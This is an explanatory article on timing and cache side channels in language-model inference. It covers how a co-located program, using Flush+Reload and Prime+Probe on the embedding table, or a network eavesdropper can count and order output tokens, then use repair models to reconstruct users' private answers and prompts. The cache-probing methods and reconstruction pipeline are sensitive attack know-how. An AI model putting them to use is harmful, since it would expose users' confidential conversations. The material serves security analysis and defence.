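# Inferring Token Positions from the Timing of Language-Model Decoding

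## How text generation unfolds in time and who can observe it

A large language model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens, one after another, and each token takes a measurable time to compute. An observer who cannot read the answer, because it sits in another program's memory or travels over an encrypted connection, may still be able to detect when tokens appear and work out how many there were and which one appeared at which time. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel, because the information escapes through a by-product of the computation, such as its duration or the traces it leaves in shared hardware.

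Timing side channels predate language models. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) showed that the time a device takes for private-key operations can reveal the key. *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* (Song, Wagner and Tian, 2001) applied timing analysis to typed passwords. The remote-login protocol SSH sends each keystroke in its own packet, so an eavesdropper can observe the rhythm of typing despite the encryption. Using this rhythm made an exhaustive password search 50 times faster.

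### Tokens, prefill and decode steps

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. A fixed vocabulary lists every token the model has. Software around the model, called the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary, and a detokenizer turns the numbers back into text. Vocabularies are large. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) studied two models, one with a vocabulary of about 32,000 entries and the other with about 128,000. Vocabularies are also mostly public, so anyone who learns a token's number can usually look up its text. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that even OpenAI has published its tokenizers.

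Generation has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt (the user's text and any standing instructions the service adds) and computes how probable each vocabulary entry is as the next token. It samples the first output token according to those probabilities. Each decode step then runs the model once with the newest token as input and produces one more token. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

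Prefill can handle the prompt tokens together because all of them exist from the outset. A model is a stack of layers, and within one layer the result for the tenth prompt token depends on what the layer below computed for tokens one to ten. None of that waits for a choice still to come, so the hardware can work on hundreds of positions at once. Output tokens are different. The model picks token *i*+1 from probabilities that depend on token *i*, and until it has picked token *i*, the input to the next step does not exist. Faster hardware shortens the steps but leaves the dependence in place. (A speed-up by the name of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in one pass, lets a single step yield more than one token.)

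Decode steps are short because the server keeps the intermediate results for all earlier tokens in memory, in the key-value cache, and computes new ones only for the latest token. This cache is unrelated to the processor caches described below. The work per step still rises a little as the text grows, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) reports that in practice the time per token stays relatively constant, which makes the sequence of output tokens usable as a clock.

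### The timing model

The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first output token. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, attribute most of it to waiting in the server's queue and to prefill. Prefill takes longer for longer prompts, and the increase is steep for very long ones. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, modelled it as proportional to the square of the prompt length, which fitted reasonably well for models of more than about three billion parameters. Under this model, doubling a long prompt would roughly quadruple the wait. The time to first token therefore gives a rough indication of prompt length, though queueing delays can obscure it.

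Once the first token appears, the gap between each output token and the next is called the inter-token delay. The average of these delays over the answer is the time per output token. Gao and colleagues ran a small model on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card and found a strong rhythm of about 100 tokens a second, or 10 milliseconds (ms) per token.

Yan and Zhang write the total latency of an answer as the time to first token plus the sum of all the inter-token delays. Cutting the sum off at token *n* gives the moment when that token appears:

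*t*(*n*) = *F* + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + … + *d*ₙ

Here *F* is the time to first token and *d*ᵢ is the delay between token *i*−1 and token *i*, so the sum has *n*−1 terms. If all the delays are about equal to *d*, the formula simplifies to *t*(*n*) ≈ *F* + (*n*−1)*d*. For example, if a service takes 400 ms to produce the first token and 20 ms for each one after it, token 51 appears at 400 + 50 × 20 = 1,400 ms.

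An observer who knows *F* and *d* can use the formula in reverse, solving for *n* from the time of an event. For an event at 1,400 ms, this gives 51. The accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of *d*. An observer who believes that the delay is 21 ms would place the same event between tokens 48 and 49, and the error grows with the length of the answer. An observer who registers every token can count them without estimating *d*, but the estimate becomes important when some tokens go unregistered.

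How much timing information an outside observer can see depends on how a service delivers its text. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending tokens singly or a few at a time as the model produces them, so that the reader can start at once. Other applications send the finished answer all at once. Zhang and colleagues note that streaming exposes both the time per output token and the number of tokens, whereas a non-streaming service exposes only the total time. The total is still informative because it grows in step with the number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues treat the prefill time as negligible, which is reasonable for long answers but less so for short ones. With the figures above, the time to first token makes up 29% of the total for an answer of 51 tokens and 4% for one of 500.

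### Value, position and count

An observer might want to learn three different things: a token's value (which vocabulary entry it is), its position (its place in the sequence), or the count (how many tokens there were).

Gao and colleagues showed that a token's value and position can leak through different signals on the same machine. Before a model can compute with a token, it uses the token's number to fetch a list of numerical features from the matching row of the embedding table. The row accessed reveals the token's value, and the time of the access reveals its position because the decode steps run strictly one after another. Each output token becomes the input to the next step, so the lookups cover the answer as well as the prompt.

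Token values without positions are an unordered set of words. Gao and colleagues give the example of "A chased B" and "B chased A", which consist of the same tokens but report opposite events. Three tokens can be arranged in only six ways, but twenty can be arranged in more than two quintillion, and choosing among them requires a good guess at the context. This problem arises with the prompt because prefill processes its tokens at nearly the same time.

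Token positions can reveal information even when the tokens' values are hidden. An observer who knows only that one token came at 1,380 ms, another at 1,400 ms, and so on can still count them. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, and Zhang and colleagues could infer the target language of translations from token counts and text lengths, with an average precision above 75% on each of three translation models. The count is also the easiest of the quantities to get, since the total response time gives an estimate even when the observer sees no individual token.

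### Two kinds of observer

One kind of observer is a program that runs on the same machine as the model without administrator rights. The operating system stops it from reading the model's memory. Gao and colleagues consider a user who runs a language model on a personal computer, perhaps to keep sensitive text off the internet, and also installs a seemingly harmless application. The application sends the model no requests and does not tamper with its software, but it must read the model's file on disk or share memory with the model in some other way. The program used by Weiss and colleagues doesn't need shared memory, but it must send the local model prompts beforehand to learn what each token looks like in the measurements, and it must run on the same processor core as the software that handles the tokens.

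Such a program times its own memory accesses and infers from them what the model's software has recently accessed. One timed access lasts well under a microsecond, while Weiss and colleagues take 10 to 30 ms as the typical gap between tokens, so there is time for tens of thousands of measurements in a single decode step.

The other kind of observer watches the network between a user and a remote service. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) consider an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same coffee-shop Wi-Fi, who can record the traffic but not decrypt it. TLS, the standard encryption of the web, hides the content of packets but not their timing. It barely hides their size, since, as they note, the encrypted data are as long as the original plus a small constant. The observer can therefore still see packet sizes, directions, timing and bursts. Using only these,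 Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, could infer which model was answering and what category of prompt the user had sent. Their benchmark covers 60,000 conversations with ten models.

This observer's timing is the less precise of the two. Capture software can record a packet's arrival to the microsecond, but the packet's travel time varies, often by milliseconds, which limits how precisely the arrival time dates the token inside. *NetEcho* (2025) also distinguishes two layers in a response's traffic, tokens and packets, and the observer sees only the packets. A packet may carry one token, several or none, so the delay between consecutive packets (the inter-packet delay) need not equal the inter-token delay. Some services deliberately widen the difference by grouping tokens or sending at fixed intervals.

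### Caches, Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

The local observer depends on the processor's caches, small and fast memories that keep copies of recently used data. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) gives access times of about 0.3 nanoseconds for the innermost cache and 50 to 150 nanoseconds for main memory. An access is a hit if the data are in the cache and a miss if the processor has to fetch them from main memory. Caches hold data in lines, commonly of 64 bytes, and group the lines into sets. Each piece of memory can go into only one set, where it competes for a few places with other data assigned to that set. Processors typically have three levels of cache. Each core has its own first and second levels, and all cores share the third, which is the largest. The hardware and operating system prevent one program from reading another's cached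 data, but they do not hide the timing difference between hits and misses, and one program's activity can turn another's hits into misses or the reverse.

Flush+Reload relies on memory that two programs share. Operating systems often keep a single copy of a file or software library for all the programs that have it open. The observer removes one line of this shared memory from the cache, waits briefly, then reloads it and times the load. A fast load means that another program has used the line in the meantime. Yarom and Falkner (2014) introduced the method in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, where they used it against encryption software and recovered an average of 96.7% of the bits of a secret key, even when observer and target ran in separate virtual machines. On their test computer, a load from the cache took 44 processor cycles and almost all loads from main memory took at least 270, so one measurement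 is normally enough to distinguish them. However, the observer misses any access that coincides with the reload, which for a language model means a missed token. Processors also speculatively load data before any program requests it, which can produce a spurious token. On a recent Intel processor, Gao and colleagues at first recorded 5.6 million false detections a second for this reason and had to adapt the method before it worked.

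In Gao and colleagues' work, the shared memory is the model file, which contains the embedding table, so an observer can watch a memory location for each vocabulary entry. Checking all 32,768 locations once takes about 3 ms on a single core, assuming about 280 cycles per load and three billion cycles per second. The resulting time resolution is much coarser than that of a single measurement, but still finer than a 10 ms decode step.

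Prime+Probe, which Tromer and colleagues describe, needs no shared memory. The observer fills a cache set with its own data, lets the other program run, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means that the other program pushed some of the data out, and so must have used memory that belongs to that set. Tromer and colleagues used this method to extract the full key of an encrypted Linux disk from 65 ms of measurements. They could average over 800 write operations that all used the same key, whereas a language model moves on to another token at every step. The method is also less exact, because it identifies a set and not a line. The first-level cache that Weiss and colleagues monitored has 64 sets. If tokens are spread evenly across them, each set corresponds to 500 tokens for a vocabulary of 32,000, and 2,000 for a vocabulary of 128,000. The classifier that Weiss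 and colleagues trained to name the token from a single measurement was right less than 1% of the time.

Weiss and colleagues therefore combined Flush+Reload with Prime+Probe. The detokenizer's code usually sits in a shared library, so Flush+Reload can show when the software is about to turn a token into text, which gives the token's position. At that moment they use Prime+Probe, whose signal is less precise, to narrow down which token it is.

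## Numbering output tokens by the rhythm of decoding

With perfect detection, an observer would number the output tokens by counting lookups in the embedding table, starting with token 1 at the first lookup after prefill. Cache measurements miss some lookups and include others that never took place, and each error shifts the numbers of all later tokens. Gao and colleagues use the regularity of decoding to find these errors. They separate the prompt from the answer, estimate how long a decode step takes, compare the gaps between detections with that duration, and then have a second language model correct the text.

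### The recording

The observer's application has no contact with the model, so it gets no signal when the user sends a prompt and has to find the start of generation in a continuous recording. The observer needs to know how the model file is laid out, which is public for the common formats, but does not need to know the model's architecture or the source code of the program that runs it.

The method works only if the embedding lookup runs on the main processor, because these measurements do not reach a graphics card's separate caches. The model's other layers may run on the card. Researchers disagree about how often the lookup runs on the main processor. Weiss and colleagues write that a model small enough for the card's memory, which they consider common, keeps its embedding table there and leaves no trace. Gao and colleagues write that mainstream local software does the lookup on the main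 processor by default, since the operation gains little from a graphics card. Their tests support this at least for the software of early 2025, when nine of the ten programs they examined did the lookup on the main processor even if a graphics card did the rest. The other condition, a model file in shared memory, also remains common. An August 2026 copy of the manual page for Debian's *llama-server*, part of the popular open-source program llama.cpp, lists memory-mapped loading as the default.

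The recording is a table with one column for each vocabulary entry and one row for each scan of the vocabulary. Each cell records how long an access took, and a fast access counts as a detection. A detection's column identifies the token and its row gives the time, so the detections yield a list of tokens and a list of times.

The model produces output token *n* at the end of one step and looks it up at the start of the next, so each lookup comes slightly after its token. This delay is about the same for every token, so it has little effect on the gaps between lookups. The last token is never looked up, because it never returns as input. An answer of *r* tokens therefore yields only *r* − 1 observations, as *SLAC* (2026) notes for a similar measurement on Apple processors. The last token is normally the special one that marks the end of the answer, in which case the observer loses no text.

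### Where the prompt ends

Prefill produces a dense burst of detections, whereas decoding produces single detections one decoding step apart. Gao and colleagues use only the gaps between consecutive detections to tell the phases apart. At least four consecutive detections less than 1 ms apart mark prefill, and a longer gap after them marks the start of decoding.

They set the threshold at 1 ms, which is less than the time the model needs for one pass, so two consecutive decode steps cannot produce lookups that close together. They assume that a prompt has at least four tokens. One core takes about 3 ms to scan the vocabulary, which would be too slow for this rule, so they divide the work among several threads.

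Suppose a prompt of 12 tokens causes detections between 100.0 and 100.6 ms, and the next ones come at 145, 155 and 165 ms. The rule places prefill at 100.0 ms and the first output token at 145 ms. The 44.4 ms gap between the last prompt detection and the first output detection is long because the prompt lookups come at the very beginning of prefill, and the model must then run through all its layers before it produces an output token. The boundary is therefore usually easy to see. The same contrast appears in measurements unrelated to the embedding table. *SparLeak* (2026), a study of shared graphics cards, describes prefill as a short, concentrated burst of computation and decoding as a long, nearly periodic sequence.

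The rule could fail for very short prompts, although chat software usually adds enough tokens to prevent this. It is more likely to fail because of prompt caching, which lets the server reuse earlier work. The Debian manual lists a prompt cache of up to 8,192 mebibytes. When a program sends almost the same prompt twice, prefill may need only a few lookups, too few to register as a burst.

Long prompts create the opposite problem. By default, llama.cpp processes a prompt in chunks of at most 512 tokens, and the pause between two chunks lasts as long as a pass through the model. An observer who applied the rule literally would mistake this pause for the start of decoding. Treating another burst as more of the prompt avoids the mistake, and experiments suggest that chunking does little harm. Gao and colleagues varied the chunk size from 32 to 256 tokens. At 32 tokens, their longest prompts,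 which averaged about 180 to 210 tokens, needed six or seven chunks. Accuracy fell slightly for small chunks, but the scores stayed within a range of about 4%. These scores measure the final text, so they would not show whether the boundary between prompt and output was slightly misplaced.

The rule also assumes that each decode step looks up only one token. Request batching, which is on by default in llama.cpp, breaks this assumption when several conversations run at once. With four conversations, each step looks up four tokens almost simultaneously and so resembles prefill. Speculative decoding, which is off by default, has a similar effect. It drafts three tokens at a time unless the user chooses another number, and the large model processes these drafts together with the newest token, which again makes four lookups. Gao and colleagues studied a single conversation on a personal computer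 with ordinary decoding, which avoids both complications.

### The period of the decode steps

The next task is to find out how long a decode step takes, even though some of the detections are wrong and others are missing. For this, Gao and colleagues discard the token values for the moment and represent each detection as an impulse, an infinitely short pulse at the moment of detection. With *m* detections at the times *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, the result is an impulse train:

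*x*(*t*) = δ(*t* − *t*₁) + δ(*t* − *t*₂) + … + δ(*t* − *t*ₘ)

The Fourier transform measures how strongly each frequency *f* is present in a signal. For an impulse train it reduces to a simple sum, and the square of its size gives the power at that frequency:

*X*(*f*) = e^(−2πi*f**t*₁) + e^(−2πi*f**t*₂) + … + e^(−2πi*f**t*ₘ)

*P*(*f*) = |*X*(*f*)|²

Each term in the sum is an arrow of length 1 that has turned through *f* × *t* full circles. If the detections come exactly 10 ms apart and *f* is 100 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), each arrow has made one more full turn than the one before, so they all point the same way. The sum of 80 such arrows has a length of 80 and a power of 6,400. At 50 Hz each arrow has made an extra half turn, so neighbours cancel out. At 200 or 300 Hz each arrow has made two or three extra full turns, which produces further peaks, called harmonics. Detections at random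 times give arrows in all directions, and the sum of 80 of them typically has a power of only about 80 at any frequency.

Gao and colleagues measured a spectrum of this form in about 0.8 seconds of output from Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini, with peaks at 106, 213, 322 and 428 Hz. These are close to multiples of 107 Hz, which corresponds to a decode step of a little over 9 ms. The paper rounds the frequency to 100 Hz but mistakenly gives the matching time per output token as about 10 microseconds. It should be 10 milliseconds, because steps of 10 microseconds would mean 100,000 tokens a second.

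The spectrum of the spurious detections is roughly flat, as expected for events at random times. Gao and colleagues could plot the real and spurious detections separately because they knew which tokens the model had produced. An observer has only the mixture, but its spectrum still has the peak. With 80 real and 20 spurious detections, the power is around 6,400 at the peak and about 100 elsewhere. Missed tokens lower the peak without moving it. The spectrum is therefore a robust way to find the period, but it does not identify which detections are spurious.

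The observer must also pick the right peak. Anyone who mistook the peak at 213 Hz for the basic frequency would think that steps last half as long as they do, and every normal gap would look as if a token were missing. Gao and colleagues use a method from speech and music analysis, where finding the pitch of a voice or an instrument poses the same problem. The method uses the harmonics together rather than just the strongest peak.

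### Missed and spurious tokens in the gaps

With the basic frequency *f*₀ the observer can express each gap between detections as a number of periods:

*g*ₖ = *f*₀ × (*t*ₖ − *t*ₖ₋₁)

A normal gap is near 1 on any machine, whether its decode steps take 10 ms or 30 ms. A missed token leaves a gap near 2. A spurious detection falls between two real tokens and splits their gap into two parts that add up to about 1. In the following example, the period is 10 ms, the model produces eight tokens, the observer misses the fourth, and a spurious detection occurs at 53 ms.

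| Detection (ms) | Gap (ms) | Gap in periods | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | Token 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | Token 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.0 | Token 3 |
| 40 | 20 | 2.0 | Token 5, after a missed token |
| 50 | 10 | 1.0 | Token 6 |
| 53 | 3 | 0.3 | Spurious token |
| 60 | 7 | 0.7 | Token 7 |
| 70 | 10 | 1.0 | Token 8 |

An observer who only counted the detections would get the correct total of eight, because the two errors cancel out, but would number the tokens at 40 and 50 ms as 4 and 5 instead of 5 and 6.

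The gaps, plotted in order, form a line near 1 with a peak wherever the observer missed a token and a valley wherever a spurious one occurred. The paper's text reverses this, attributing the peaks to false positives (spurious tokens) and the valleys to false negatives (missed tokens). The figure caption and the slides by Gao and colleagues are correct. The text also explains that removing a real detection doubles the gap, which supports the caption.

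Timing alone cannot resolve some errors. If the observer misses the token at 30 ms and a spurious detection comes at 31 ms, the gaps are 1.1 and 0.9 token intervals, which look normal. The numbering is correct, but one of the words is false. If a spurious detection comes at 50.5 ms, right after a real one at 50 ms, the short gap shows that one of the two is spurious, but not which one.

Engineers know the problem in a more general form from radar and other pulsed signals. *Mathematical Optimization-Based Period Estimation with Outliers and Missing Observations* (2024) models the arrival of pulse *i* as

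*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ*T* + *b* + *ε*ᵢ

where *T* is the period, *b* the starting point, *ε*ᵢ a small error and *x*ᵢ the pulse's number in the sequence. When no pulse is missing, *x*ᵢ is simply *i*. With missing pulses the numbers are unknown, and the task is to find whole numbers in increasing order that fit the arrival times, while setting aside false detections. For a language model, *x*ᵢ is the token position.

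### How long a single clock stays accurate

Under that model, one can fix the period and the starting point once, lay an even grid over the whole answer, and give each detection the number of the nearest grid line. This suits pulses with independent timing errors, but each decode step begins only when the previous one has ended. A step that takes 1 ms too long therefore delays all later steps by 1 ms, and such deviations add up.

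Gao and colleagues do not calculate how quickly this spoils the grid, but a rough estimate is easy to make. Assume that the durations of the steps vary independently, with a standard deviation of a fraction *s* of the period. The variances add up over *n* steps, so the standard deviation of the accumulated error, measured in periods, is

*s* × √*n*

*On Entropy and Bit Patterns of Ring Oscillator Jitter* (2021) describes the same growth in electronic circuits where each switching event triggers the next. The variance of the timing error rises almost linearly with the number of cycles.

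Gao and colleagues got their best results with a variation of 0.08 in their artificial training data, which suggests a value for *s*. Because this value was not measured on real decode steps, it is plausible only as an order of magnitude. The table also shows half and twice that value.

| Variation per step (*s*) | Steps until the error reaches a quarter period | Steps until it reaches half a period |
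|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 39 | 156 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.16 | 2 | 10 |

A token whose timing is off by more than half a period lies closer to a wrong grid line, so it gets the wrong number. With *s* = 0.08 and normally distributed errors, the chance of this is about 5% after 10 steps and 32% after 39. The answers in Gao and colleagues' experiments averaged 165 tokens. After that many steps, the typical error is a whole period, and the nearest grid line is wrong more often than right.

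An inaccurate estimate of the period adds to this. If it is 1% off, the grid is wrong by half a period after 50 tokens, even if every step takes the same time. A 0.8-second recording can separate frequencies about 1.25 Hz apart, which is a little more than 1% of 107 Hz, although a clear peak allows a finer estimate.

The period can also drift. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, estimates that the median decoding speed of OpenAI's Codex fell from about 74 tokens a second with 12,000 tokens of input to about 55 with 185,000, so the typical step grew from 13.5 to 18.2 ms. If steps lengthen at the same rate within an answer, the effect over 100 tokens is negligible, but after 1,000 tokens a count based on the initial period would be off by about one token. The speeds also varied widely at any given input length, probably in part because of the load on the service.

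On busy shared servers, a single decoding step may take far longer than expected. *VelServe* (2026), a paper on scheduling such servers, calculates that if only 1% of steps ran late, 95% of 300-token answers would contain at least one late step. With an existing scheduler that leaves no safety margin, 1.4% to 4% of steps ran late. One long delay puts all the remaining grid lines in the wrong place.

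It is therefore safer to judge each gap separately, restarting the clock at every detection. Errors then accumulate only across consecutive missed tokens. If the observer misses one token, the gap averages two periods, with a standard deviation of 0.08 × √2, or about 0.11 periods. The observer miscounts the missing tokens if the gap deviates by more than half a period, which happens about once in 100,000 times. The observer would have to miss nine tokens in a row for this risk to reach 5%, the same as for a single clock after ten steps.

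Even when an observer measures local gaps, a step that takes twice as long as usual looks exactly like a missed token. An observer who assumes a token was missed will number all the later tokens one too high. The observer cannot distinguish the two cases from timing alone but can do so by reading the text, because a sentence that is already complete cannot be missing a token.

### Correcting the text with a second model

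Gao and colleagues train a language model, here called the repair model, to combine the two kinds of evidence. It takes the list of detected tokens, each with its normalised gap, and outputs the corrected answer. At every point it has to insert a missing token, delete a spurious one or leave the text as it is.

Words and timing reveal different errors. In an example from Gao and colleagues, "brands that are exit known", the grammar alone marks "exit" as spurious. A missed word can be harder to notice. If the observer misses "not" in "the drug is not safe", the remaining sentence is still grammatical, and only the double gap after "is" shows that a token is missing, though not which one. The repair model fills the gap with a token that fits the context, so a restored name or number may be a guess even when its position is correct.

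Training such a model normally requires recordings paired with the correct text, which this observer lacks because it never interacts with the target. Gao and colleagues therefore made artificial recordings. They collected answers that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had generated for public sets of prompts and gave each token a time, drawing the length of every step from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation *s*. They then removed each token with probability *p* and, with the same probability, added a random vocabulary entry at a random time. With *p* = 0.2, a 100-token answer loses about 20 real tokens and gains about 20 false ones. Because the times are in periods rather than milliseconds, the same training data work for fast and slow machines.

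Accuracy remained high for values of *p* from 10% to 40% and began to fall above 50%. The variation *s* had a clearer optimum, at 0.08. When *s* is much larger, the artificial steps lose their regularity and the model no longer learns to rely on the gaps.

### Accuracy across models and programs

The main experiment covered five target models and five sets of prompts, from general conversation to questions about a given passage. The target models ran in llama.cpp, and the repair model was a specially trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Gao and colleagues removed training examples whose prompts closely resembled test prompts. They measured character similarity, which is 100% minus the share of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to obtain the true text. Outputs averaged 94.8%, or about 52 corrections per 1,000 characters.

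| Target model | Average character similarity | Range over the five prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 10B | 98% | 93.2–99.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 90.4–99.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95% | 89.8–98.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 90.1–98.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 90% | 87.7–92.1% |

Four of the five models scored lowest on the questions about a passage, where their answers were shortest, averaging 20 to 62 tokens. A single error affects the score more when the text is short, and a short recording gives less data for estimating the period.

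Character similarity is weak evidence of absolute positions. If the repair model leaves one spurious token at the beginning of a 100-token answer, the text is still almost perfect, but every real token has the wrong number. Two other measures in the same experiment give better evidence about order. One counts the words that the reconstructed and true texts share, regardless of order, and the other counts only shared words that appear in the same order. Both averaged 96.3%, and they differed by at most 0.1 percentage points in any of the 25 combinations of model and prompt set, so nearly all the words that the method recovered were in the right order relative to each other.

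Gao and colleagues also compared the meaning of the texts by using a model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists were. The outputs averaged 98.7% similarity. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to the prompts, but the results table lists it for the outputs. To interpret the scale, they asked 100 people whether reconstructed sentences revealed the private content of the originals. A majority said yes at scores above 77%, and 99.1% of the outputs exceeded that level.

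A smaller test examined ten programs for running models locally, among them Ollama, LM Studio and GPT4All, with 20 samples each. The method succeeded on all ten when the model ran on the main processor, and on nine when a graphics card took over most of the work. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which moved the embedding lookup to the card as well. In the successful cases, similarity of meaning for outputs ranged from 88.6% to 99.7%. The repair model needed no new training for any of them, which supports the idea that normalised gaps carry over from one system to another. However, the ten programs are not fully independent, because Ollama and GPT4All both use llama.cpp internally, as Weiss and colleagues point out. Further small tests on three Intel processors and under Windows gave similar results, but none of the tests used a processor from another manufacturer.

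### How much the timing contributes

Gao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. For this test they used Llama 3.1 8B as the base of the repair model, with Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini as targets.

| Change | Loss in character similarity of outputs |
|---|---|
| Times without normalisation | 3.0 points |
| No repair model, detected tokens simply joined together | 10.3 points |
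| Repair model without timing | 12.7 points |

Normalisation contributes the least, presumably because a language model can learn to compare neighbouring times on its own. More surprisingly, a repair model without timing scored 2.4 points lower than no repair at all. Without the time gaps, it apparently could not locate the errors well enough, and its corrections damaged more text than they restored. On this evidence, the whole benefit of the repair depends on timing. The paper does not specify whether the researchers retrained the repair model for this comparison. If they did not, some of the loss may come from using an input format that was absent from its training data.

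The 12.7 points still understate how much timing helps the observer. Even the simply joined tokens are in the order in which the observer detected them, which also comes from timing, and none of the changes removed that order. Repair models based on Llama and GPT-4o-mini performed similarly, so the unrepaired outputs probably had a character similarity of a little over 80%. For prompts, whose tokens the model looks up almost simultaneously, the unrepaired list reached only 29.8%.

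## Why prompt tokens lose their order

An observer can number output tokens because the model looks up each one in a separate decode step. But during prefill, the model fetches the embedding-table rows for all the prompt tokens together, before running its first layer. According to Gao and colleagues, these lookups interleave or overlap in no predictable order. The observer therefore recovers the prompt's tokens only as an unordered set.

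Prompt tokens can lose their order because several processor cores may each handle part of the prompt at the same time. The limited resolution of the measurement is another cause. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, a row of the table takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, which a processor can copy in roughly a microsecond. Even a single core fetching the rows in prompt order would finish a 12-token prompt within a few dozen microseconds. The observer takes longer than that to scan the whole vocabulary, even when several cores share the work. All the lookups therefore tend to fall within one round of checks, and the observer detects them in the order it checks the memory locations.

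Repeated words are also a problem because Flush+Reload shows whether another program has used a memory location since the last check, but not how many times. A word that occurs five times in the prompt may therefore register only once.

### How many orders are possible

The prompts "A chased B" and "B chased A" cause the same three lookups, so nothing in the recording tells them apart. In general, *N* different tokens can stand in

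*N*! = *N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 2 × 1

orders. For a short question of 12 tokens that is about 479 million, and for a prompt of 200 tokens about 8 × 10³⁷⁴. Repetition lowers the number, but not by much. If one word fills 12 of the 200 places, about 1.6 × 10³⁶⁶ orders remain.

Nearly all of these are gibberish, which a language model can rule out. The difficult cases have more than one order that makes sense. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a model to unscramble sentences from Wikipedia, then tested it on two sets of 1,000 constructed sentences. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one of the nouns can do the throwing, but only 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", which is about chance. Its mistakes on real sentences were often fluent. For example, it turned a question about the effect on India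 if Donald Trump became president of the US into one about the effect on the US if Trump became president of India.

A language model can also understand words and still fail to put them in the right order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with a single conventional order. Without step-by-step reasoning, the best model restored 31% of them, although the models often explained the meaning correctly. With it, the best result was 62%.

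### Restoring order from context

Gao and colleagues also use the model's answer, which they have already recovered with the help of the decoding rhythm. Answers often repeat part of the question, so an answer that begins "Sam beat John because he had trained harder" shows the order of the names in the question. They therefore train a second language model that takes the recovered answer, followed by the unordered prompt tokens, and outputs the most likely prompt. To make training examples, they took prompts from public collections, shuffled the tokens, and used an ordinary language model to answer the original prompts.

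The order of the prompt's tokens is inferred from language. Timing separates the prompt from the answer and helps to recover the answer, but it doesn't help to order the tokens within the prompt. The second model can therefore detect every token correctly and still choose the wrong order. Leaving the timing out of the answer's repair made the answers considerably worse but lowered the prompts' character similarity by only 1.2 points.

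They also tested how much each source of information contributes, using Llama 3.1 8B as the second model. It reached a character similarity of 76.2%.

| Information used | Character similarity of prompts | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens and recovered answer | 76.2% | 96.9% |
| Prompt tokens without the answer | 59.1% | not reported |
| Answer without the prompt tokens | 55.2% | 91.5% |
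| Prompt tokens simply joined together, no second model | 29.8% | 66.1% |

Removing the answer lowers the score by 17.1 points, and removing the second model lowers it by 46.4. The unordered tokens and the answer are about equally useful on their own. They complement each other because the tokens supply exact words, such as names, that the answer may not mention, and the answer helps put those words in order.

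### Accuracy and prompt length

In the main experiment, with GPT-4o-mini as the second model, the average character similarity of the prompts was 82.7%, but it fell steeply as the prompts got longer. The following table gives the mean over the five target models for each set of prompts. The last two columns give the same two word measures used for the outputs, the first of which does not depend on word order.

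| Prompt set | Average length in tokens | Character similarity | Shared words | Shared words in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (short factual questions) | 12–13 | 87% | 92% | 89% |
| UltraChat (general conversation) | 19–21 | 87% | 93% | 90% |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 30–33 | 75% | 86% | 78% |
| ChatGPT-Roles (instructions to play a role) | 48–57 | 70% | 84% | 79% |
| SQuAD2 (questions about a passage) | 180–209 | 33% | 54% | 45% |

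The overall figure mostly reflects short prompts, because NQ-Open and UltraChat supply about three quarters of the prompts and SQuAD2 only 3%. If all five sets counted equally, the average would be about 70%. For prompts near 200 tokens, the scores ranged from 32% to 34% depending on the target model.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to the factorial growth in the number of possible orders. That is probably only part of the explanation, because on the long prompts the second model also got nearly half of the words wrong, regardless of order. It often paraphrased, which lowers both the number of correct words and the character score.

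The last two columns are the best evidence on order. Their values were practically identical for outputs. For prompts they averaged 89.9% and 85.8%, and the gap widened from about 3 points on the shortest prompts to 9 on the longest. Character similarity is a poorer guide because it can be high even when the meaning is reversed. "A chased B" and "B chased A" differ in only two of ten characters, so they are 80% similar. They share all three words, but at most one of the three can be matched in order.

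### Small prefill batches

The timing does reveal some order when the software processes the prompt in several chunks. Tokens within a chunk remain unordered, but every token in the first chunk comes before every token in the second. With chunks of 32, a 200-token prompt forms six full chunks and one of eight tokens, which leaves

(32!)⁶ × 8! ≈ 1.3 × 10²¹⁷

possible orders instead of 8 × 10³⁷⁴. Measured in bits, the chunk boundaries supply about 42% of the information needed to fix the order. With chunks of a single token, the prompt would be as easy to number as the answer.

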